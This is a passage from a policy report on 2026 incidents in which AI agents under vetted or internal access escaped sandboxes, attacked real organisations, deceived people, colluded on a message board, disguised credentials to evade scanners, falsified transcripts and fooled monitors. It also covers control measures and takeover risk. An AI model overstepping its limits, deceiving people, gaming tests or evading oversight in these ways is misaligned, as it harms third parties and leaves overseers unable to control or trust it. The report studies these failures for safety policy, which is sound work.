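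A partner's agent software therefore probably rarely adds an affordance that nobody had thought of, but normally creates combinations that nobody tested. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from only two accounts, both by experienced security teams that chose to publish their methods and were working on their own company's code. Partners that test live systems may give their agents much broader access and have more reason to keep the details private.

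An untested combination of model and harness matters more for some risks than for others. If the concern is what a malicious partner could achieve, a demanding test in a strong harness gives useful information about what the model could do in other harnesses, though it may underestimate what the model could do in the best ones. AISI says it underestimated what models could do on its shorter tasks because it used a simple scaffold and a low token limit.

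Such a test is a much poorer guide to what an agent will do when it isn't told to attack. AISI explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack the simulated network, so the results show its skill rather than its inclination. Whether an agent that should only examine code will try out a flaw on a live server depends partly on whether it can reach one from the partner's network, which the developer may never know.

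Notes shared between agents make it harder to judge what the system can do, because they can combine permissions that a partner granted separately. Suppose one agent can read a company's configuration files but has no network connection, and another can connect to the company's servers but has no passwords. Each looks safe alone, but if the first saves a password to the shared notes, the second can use it to log in, which gives the system access that nobody approved.

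## Vetted testers whose restricted models reached the internet

In July 2026, an agent in a security test by the UK government's AISI posted its account details in a public place so that other agents doing the same test could use them. Later agents found and used them. Nobody at AISI had told the agents to cooperate.

AISI is about as strong a candidate for vetted access as any, because it has its own security team and exists to find dangers in new models before their public release. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI, as a trusted testing partner, can switch off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure a model's full capabilities. AISI had also connected its agents to the open internet. The case is therefore close to an experiment in vetting the user without restricting what the model can do.

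Anthropic had similar trouble with tests that an outside company had built for it. There, both companies believed that the internet connection was closed.

### AISI's test

AISI made 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges, to compare a new range with one it already used. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent practises attacks, for example by trying to retrieve protected data. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and that separation held, but the agents could reach the internet without breaking out of the sandbox.

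Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. Most of the 19 were steps in one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

That agent first tried permitted methods, which failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then tried to get malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the test, using fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent called it an honest mistake and tried again. It stopped only when it reached its token limit.

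The agent considered whether the situation was real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent concluded that the year probably was 2026 and that GitHub was "genuinely real". The agent still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

### How often Mythos 5 overstepped

AISI's totals are enough to calculate a rate for each model. Ten runs contained unsanctioned actions, and one of them was Sol's, which leaves nine for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count.

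| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos 5** | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| **Five other models together** | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The rates are rough because there were so few runs. If the runs were independent, 9 out of 43 would be consistent with a true rate for Mythos 5 between about 11% and 35%. The real uncertainty is wider because some agents reused what others had left online, so the runs were not fully independent. The other five models did not overstep in any run, but this is also weak evidence because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that overstepped in 20% of runs would still have about a 13% chance of completing nine without doing so.

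Some of the tasks also mistakenly prohibited the agent from using the part of the network it needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with these instructions. These are not the same 10 runs as those with unsanctioned actions on the internet. The attempts harmed nobody because they took place in a simulation, but they are a reason not to rely on a written prohibition to restrict what this model does.

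AISI thinks models turn to more transgressive methods when a task is nearly impossible. It does not think the mistake fully explains the behaviour, because in some runs an agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

### Why the internet was open

AISI gives two reasons for connecting its agents to the internet. A human attacker would have access, so a test without it could underestimate what a model can do. The agents also needed to download tools.

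AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people. Until then, it had not been clear that a model with alignment training needed such instructions. Mozilla's system carries a similar risk because each new model can inherit a weaker model's permissions.

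Agents could have downloaded the tools they needed from a store of approved software that blocked uploads, so the need for tools does not justify a connection this broad. AISI had the means to restrict access, since it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Realism is a better reason for the broad connection, because some attacks on a real company depend on the outside internet, and a tester who closes the connection may never learn whether a model could carry them out.

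### What limited the damage

AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident and credits much of this to ordinary good practice. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being careful.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and there was no monitoring of the evaluation itself.

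Vetting had some value here. AISI had staff who could recognise the problem, and it told GitHub, the people affected and the public what had happened. A customer with less expertise, or more to lose from publicity, might not have recognised the problem or disclosed it. But AISI responded only after the agents had spent up to three days acting against strangers.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then searched its own records. The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems.

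Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It dated from January and was in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

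All four incidents happened in evaluations built by Irregular, a company that makes security tests for AI developers. The models were told to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of data. They were also told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

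| Model | Runs | How it left the exercise | Real effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6 (early version)** | 1 | Accidentally cut off its own target and could not end the task | Took control of an outside machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 4 | Found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and, in the run Anthropic studied most closely, altered them and deleted an account |
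| **Claude Mythos 5** | 1 | Tried to reach its target through a public software registry | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database |
| **Internal research model** | 1 | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule | Broke into one outside organisation's systems, then stopped |

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. The registry removed the package within an hour. As in AISI's case, other people's routine defences limited the damage, but they did not work everywhere. When Anthropic published its first account on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations then known to be affected, and neither had noticed anything, although the earliest of those incidents dated from April.

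In its first account, Anthropic said the techniques were basic and involved no complex vulnerabilities. Limited skill, which METR credited with keeping catastrophic risk low, did not provide protection in this case.

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about 1 in 23,500, whereas Mythos 5 overstepped in about 1 in 5 of its runs at AISI. The rates differ partly because Anthropic counted successful break-ins, while AISI counted attempts. Anthropic's figure also pools several models, including older ones, whereas AISI's is for Mythos 5 alone. Neither figure measures how often models do this in ordinary work.

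Anthropic had vetted its partner, but the only network restriction was a sentence in the instructions telling the model it had no internet access. Nobody had checked whether the machines were offline. The sentence may have made things worse by giving the model a reason to treat any website it reached as a simulation.

### Replaying the runs with altered evidence

If the models had honestly mistaken real companies for simulated ones, better evidence should have stopped them. Anthropic's researchers tested this by resampling. They cut off the record of a run at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and let the model continue from there many times.

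The Mythos 5 replays began just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package. Stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in roughly 45% of replays however strong those signs were. An explicit statement that it had reached a live host on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

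The model could recognise signs that the systems were real. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's tool calls one at a time, the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified about 1% as real in its reasoning.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. A firewall, unlike a reminder, stays equally effective over the hundreds of turns an agent takes in a day's work.

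The other models had different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise gave it permission. More proof that the company was real had almost no effect on how often the model acted against it (67%, down from 69%). A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of those cases involved only reading. A direct message from the operator cut it to zero. A clear statement of scope would probably have prevented this model's attack.

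The internal research model mainly needed a way to end a broken task without penalty. When Anthropic gave it a command for this, it stopped in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task eight times, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. Checking a partner's identity or purpose would not reveal a fault like that.

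Replays can distort the results because the model continues from a record that contains its earlier misbehaviour, which may encourage more of it. AI models also did much of the grading. Anthropic reasonably trusts the comparisons between conditions, which are what matter here, more than the absolute rates.

### Repeating the incidents in simulation

Anthropic also built a new test in which an AI auditor set up exercises on a simulated internet. The exercises could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

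These are not estimates of what happens in real use, because the auditor was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour and the tasks left no honest way to succeed. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning also correctly described at least part of the situation as fake, a confound that no simulation can fully remove.

A second test used ordinary software and data work that the agent could not finish without crossing a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried most often, in 70% of runs, so the behaviour is not limited to hacking exercises or restricted models. Mythos 5.1 never tried in this test, but it went outside its sandbox in about a fifth of the scenarios in Anthropic's weakened-sandbox test. A customer deciding how much access to give the model would reach very different conclusions from these two tests.

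AISI also recreated its own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They also rewrote the summary the model was working from to make clear that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Other developers' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

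The models differed more in Anthropic's replays of the AISI case. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

The two organisations disagree about why newer models do better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Anthropic has some evidence for its view, since a version of Mythos 5 with more alignment training reasoned less tendentiously than the released one in tests. But those tests were also simulated, so they do not settle which explanation is right.

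Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. That seems right, because Mythos 5 described the real internet as simulated while it was attacking people on it.

### Which safeguards would have caught the incidents

Anthropic checked its safeguards against the three incidents it had studied in depth.

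| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber classifiers used on public models** | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| **Claude Code's automatic check on each action** | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
| **Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards** | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| **New monitors that can halt a run** | Caught | Caught | Caught |

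The cyber classifiers caught every case, but they are little use to testers. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise, and would have stopped the evaluation before the model had done anything wrong. Vetted penetration testers would face the same problem, so the safeguards for Red Team Access let such work through. The classifiers therefore protect the public when members of the public use the model, but vetting removes them for the users whose agents are most likely to be carrying out attacks.

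The check on each action comes from auto mode, a setting that lets Anthropic's coding agent work with fewer approvals. The check would have disrupted two of the incidents. It mostly missed the third, perhaps because the run looked like a normal exercise, which the check was instructed to allow.

The monitor that reads transcripts afterwards failed on the worst case, flagging only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. This slightly weakens confidence in the search of 481 million transcripts, which also relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models' records. Anthropic does not say whether that reviewer saw the reasoning.

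The new monitors caught everything, but Anthropic built them after the summer's incidents to detect this kind of behaviour, so a miss would have been alarming. The simplest remedy is to cut the environments off from the internet, which both companies thought was already the case. Anthropic believes this would have prevented all four incidents.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had been given false information about their surroundings and had acted on it, arguably reasonably, but said that Mythos 5's persistence fell short of ideal behaviour. It was somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting when it identified its target as real.

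eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that by the end of August Anthropic had broadened its account of the AISI episode, blaming both security controls and model behaviour. On 9 September it extended that judgement to its own four incidents. The configuration error was still the immediate cause, but Anthropic now also described two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and the other was recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

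Anthropic conceded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. The hopeful example had also weakened. When researchers replayed the research model from the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original result may have been luck.

It is harder to establish whether Mythos 5 knew what it was doing, which matters because Shah and colleagues define a system as misaligned only if it knowingly causes harm. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and found signs of "this is real" in 19% of the 234 actions where the written reasoning referred to a simulation. The tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. The replays are better evidence, because a model that acknowledges its target may be real and continues at the same rate is at least indifferent to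 whether the target is real.

The September assessment also reported that none of the models had pursued a goal of its own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. The last two findings are less reassuring given AISI's incident, which the assessment left out. In that incident, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and one agent left instructions for others.

Anthropic has not found a single root cause, but it is now reasonably confident that removing one set of tasks from Mythos 5's training was a mistake. The tasks were impossible by design and rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version with these tasks and another without them, and the second version's training also discouraged needless clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version, which staff found much more usable. It had scored slightly worse on alignment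 tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. In the later simulated exercise, Opus 4.8 took severely harmful actions in 39% of runs, less than half the rate for Mythos 5. Anthropic had never tested a model on a cyber exercise that mixed real and simulated clues and had no permitted solution. So when Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners, it relied on an assessment that had missed the behaviour most relevant to partners who would use the model for security work.

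### How far the evidence reaches

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that these agents "went rogue." "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks the more immediate danger is people who deliberately give capable agents the tools and access to do harm.

In every one of these runs, the model was given an offensive task with its cyber safeguards off. Many of the tasks were very hard or had become impossible, and the scope was often unclear. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions never stated which systems were in bounds. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. AISI cannot say how likely it is outside testing.

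But these conditions are unusual mainly for the public. A vetted penetration tester gives a model offensive assignments, faces fewer classifiers and may let an agent work for many hours. Sometimes the target goes offline halfway through. A professional test should at least come with a written scope, which would probably have restrained Opus 4.7. The fading reminders are a reason to doubt that a written scope would have restrained Mythos 5 for long.

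The small number of events is harder to fix. The two cases consist of 17 runs, 10 of them by Mythos 5, so they are much better evidence about that model than about frontier models in general. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, nevertheless argues that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a persistent problem. He told Scientific American that the companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it and still cannot.

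Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the summer's cases involved different failures of containment but shared a lack of monitoring. Good monitoring would let a tester keep the internet connection that makes an exercise realistic. It would also have made AISI's three days much shorter. But monitoring has to work against models like Mythos 5, whose reasoning had already persuaded one monitor not to raise the alarm. If a test doesn't need the internet, closing the connection is safer.

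Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how people see its models, although its conclusions became less flattering as it investigated further. METR should be able to check them, because it has an agreement to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and permission to talk to staff. AISI also planned to have METR review its incident, and XenoSpectrum listed that review as still to come in late October. Meanwhile, Anthropic has reduced outside testing somewhat by keeping Mythos 5.1 out of the UK's pre-release tests.

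METR also tests powerful models, and METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party. This suggests that a vetted tester can avoid this kind of incident, but the scan may have missed one. Anthropic's first search missed an incident because it left out a whole set of transcripts.

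## Models used only inside the company that built them

OpenAI never meant to release the research model that drove the July break-in at Hugging Face, and only the company's own staff could use it.

Internal use is the strictest limit a developer can put on who uses a model. It makes misuse less likely, because the company knows its employees and can watch what they do. But employees can connect an agent to systems that no customer could. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI's staff may give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and the company's internal infrastructure.

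AI companies also run large numbers of agents internally. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. In November OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

### Measuring what internal agents can use

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research use "handoff" to mean a company gradually delegating AI research to its own agents. The agents first do the research, then review one another's work, and may eventually decide what to research and which models to deploy. A misaligned agent in that position could pass its misalignment on to the next model, or sabotage the tests that would reveal it.

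The public knows little about how extensively companies use their own models internally, so the report proposes metrics that companies could share with governments.

| What to measure | How to measure it | Figures the report cites |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy** | Grade each kind of research task from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (fully autonomous) | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February |
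| **Affordances and permissions** | Record the computing power, training runs and evaluation suites that agents can use without approval | None |
| **Quality of review** | Plant flaws in agents' work and count how many get past both monitors and people | None for human reviewers |
| **Speed of response** | Time each stage from an agent's action to the repair | In one OpenAI incident, 15 minutes to an alert, 3 more to a human review and 2.5 hours to a halt |

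An agent's autonomy and what it can affect need to be measured separately. An agent that makes code run faster on AI chips may work without supervision but affect only how efficiently models run, while an agent that designs and trains new models could shape its own successor.

Pistillo and colleagues would start with the computing power an agent can spend without approval. More of it lets the agent run more and larger experiments and start more helper agents. Suppose an agent may spend 1,000 chip-hours a week on improving a training method but uses 100 of them to practise evading the company's monitors. Least privilege may not stop this, because the agent needs the same tools for both activities. If each experiment needed its own approved budget, the agent would have to request those 100 hours or hide them inside a legitimate experiment.

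To show how much computing power matters, the report cites an estimate by leading AI researchers that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of its present computing power would probably make less research progress than it does today. An agent needs far less computing power to break into a badly protected server. The computing power available to an agent is therefore a better guide to what it could do to future models than to what it could do to outsiders, which depends more on its network access and credentials.

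Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, the weekly total must be between 50 million and 100 million. At that volume, even a one-in-a-billion chance of a serious incident per transcript would produce one every 10 to 20 weeks. Reading so few flagged transcripts may be reasonable, because most of this activity is presumably harmless and automated filters pick out the worst cases. But no company has published a test of how well its human reviewers perform.

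### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. It had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff monitored access, and the model began doing things they had not asked for.

In one case, an internal OpenAI model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's rules told entrants to submit to GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules, spending about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then publishing its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting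 entries cite it. The leak did no obvious harm, but if the model had published a company secret, OpenAI could not have taken it back.

In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to retrieve them. When a security scanner blocked a login credential, the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. Its messages to the user described what it was doing. That is better than hiding it, but a user who leaves an agent running overnight may read the messages too late to intervene.

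OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed this behaviour. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a sandbox limit, so a test of a few minutes could show fairly well how they behaved. The new model kept looking for a way round the limit. OpenAI's controls also judged one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. On long runs the model also became worse at remembering its instructions, a weakness that Anthropic later found in Mythos 5 using replays.

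OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer and built a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked at it. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, which may have been rated low partly because it happened to time out before running.

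OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of use. Stricter vetting of the initial users would not have helped, but starting with a few monitored users let the company find the problems before it widened access.

Longer tests should help, though a model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, surprisingly, models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests had some value for comparing models.

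### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of what happened in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, focuses on what the agents did and why.

On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. The agents came from several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal research model, which was similar in size. OpenAI had given them no internet access and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they got past both restrictions. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack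 on Hugging Face.

The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers. But they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

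The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Other agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, a large group of linked computers. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

The agents divided up the work and pooled computing power from runs that were supposed to be separate, so the group could do more than a limit on each agent's budget would suggest. Pistillo and colleagues are right to want to measure groups of agents as well as single ones. Some agents refused to take part in the attack. One hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

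OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. In late May, during training, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, agents caused an outage. The security team removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected system, but the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day.

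OpenAI had restricted the model to its own staff, but it also ran the tests without many of the safeguards in its products, as is usual for such tests. The company later found that running a model in the ordinary ChatGPT harness, with the usual instructions, could cut its tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI was also not running the monitors that read models' reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though that estimate probably benefits from hindsight.

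The outside investigation has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July, which excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster. To read about 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they marked a gap. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. This matters beyond one incident because companies often rely on such records to find out what an agent did.

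An affordance restriction can therefore fail against a capable model even after the developer has tested it, as OpenAI had with this sandbox. The earlier worked example assumed that offline runs stay offline, but here one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

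Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, sees a more general danger in the incident. In lectures presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and were not trying to take full control. These differences are large, since the agents were only trying to get a passing score, but the sandbox would not have contained agents with worse aims any better.

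### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first paused every research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. OpenAI says this brought great cost and delay.

OpenAI made a more lasting change in October, when it cut off frontier models' internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff and release to customers. A model must pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next.

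During research, OpenAI keeps models behind several layers of isolation. If its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Once staff start using the model, they may give it much wider access, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring. The ban on internet access therefore does not cover everyday internal work, where agents can reach the company's code and infrastructure.

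OpenAI also uses its strongest models to attack its own containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes agents that found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. This is a sensible test because the attackers are about as capable as the models being contained, but it cannot prove that no way out remains. A misaligned tester might also not report a weakness it finds, so people need to check the results by other means.

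OpenAI built the central halt, called Control Room, after another failure. In September a research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm and a person saw it, but the run continued for about 2.5 hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff unsure whether they should stop it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

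Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how Control Room works.

1. A researcher's job requests an identification number from Control Room. Any job that runs agents must have an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough.
2. The job sends this number with every request for output from a model.
3. The software that runs the model asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
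4. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room refuses all its further requests. The model can produce nothing more for that job after 35 seconds at most.

If Control Room fails, every request is refused. The halt also does not depend on the researcher's code, which changes often and which an agent might be able to alter.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop the job. In the September incident, the alert took 15 minutes and a person began looking 3 minutes later, so most of the delay came after that. Under a rule OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the alert again took 15 minutes, a run would then last about 46 minutes after the first bad action, which is far better than 2.5 hours but still long enough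 for an agent to do a great deal.

The safety cases are at an early stage too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should not continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) without structured safety documents. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

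### Keeping the strongest models inside

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions described models that are far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some think the companies can solve the problem, while others want them to stop training new models.

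Staff and outside researchers are also debating a middle course, in which the companies would use future frontier models only internally. Outsiders might still benefit through products for business, science or mathematics, much as Claude Security's customers receive a Mythos model's findings but cannot prompt it. Neither company has adopted this policy. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only a week before the Axios report.

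The case for keeping a model internal is strong if the main worry is that outsiders will misuse it. Criminals cannot sign up for it, and partners cannot connect it to agent software that the developer has never seen. It runs only on computers the developer controls, where something like Control Room can stop a run.

The case for keeping a model internal is much weaker if the worry is misalignment. Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. OpenAI's experience supports this, since its long-running model and the model behind the Hugging Face attack were both internal and both reached the outside world. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also notes researchers' warnings that internal testing and use carry their own risks.

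An internal-only policy might increase some of those risks, because a company that cannot sell its best model has more reason to use it for research, where it may have access to its successor's training. If tests lead employees to think a model cannot be controlled, that is a better argument for limiting what it can do inside the company, or for not training it, than for keeping it from customers.

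Outsiders would also learn less about a model used only inside the company, because customers and independent researchers could not test it. Companies usually publish safety reports when they release a model. Pistillo and colleagues note that these reports do not cover how a company uses agents in its own research.

One remedy is to let outside assessors work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers at GovAI and elsewhere, recommends that assessors examine how developers monitor internal agents, what permissions those agents have and how well aligned the models are. It also calls for continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter.

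On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments concern models in training and internal use. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors, but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, testing claims including that models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

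## Technical conditions on vetted access

A developer that lets outsiders run a restricted model in their own software can set rules for how they run it. In August 2026, after tested models had attacked real organisations, Anthropic set such rules for its outside testers, covering the sandbox, the task, the instructions and the monitoring. OpenAI's conditions for Daybreak deal mostly with where and for whom a customer may use a model.

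### Anthropic's practices for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the summer's incidents, then resumed them under new practices that add several layers of defence. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the test environment.

By default, every cyber evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access and only one outside connection, to the model's API. The API keys should stay outside the sandbox, where an agent cannot take them and use them to make its own requests. Testers should verify this setup before every evaluation. That rule addresses the immediate cause of Anthropic's four incidents.

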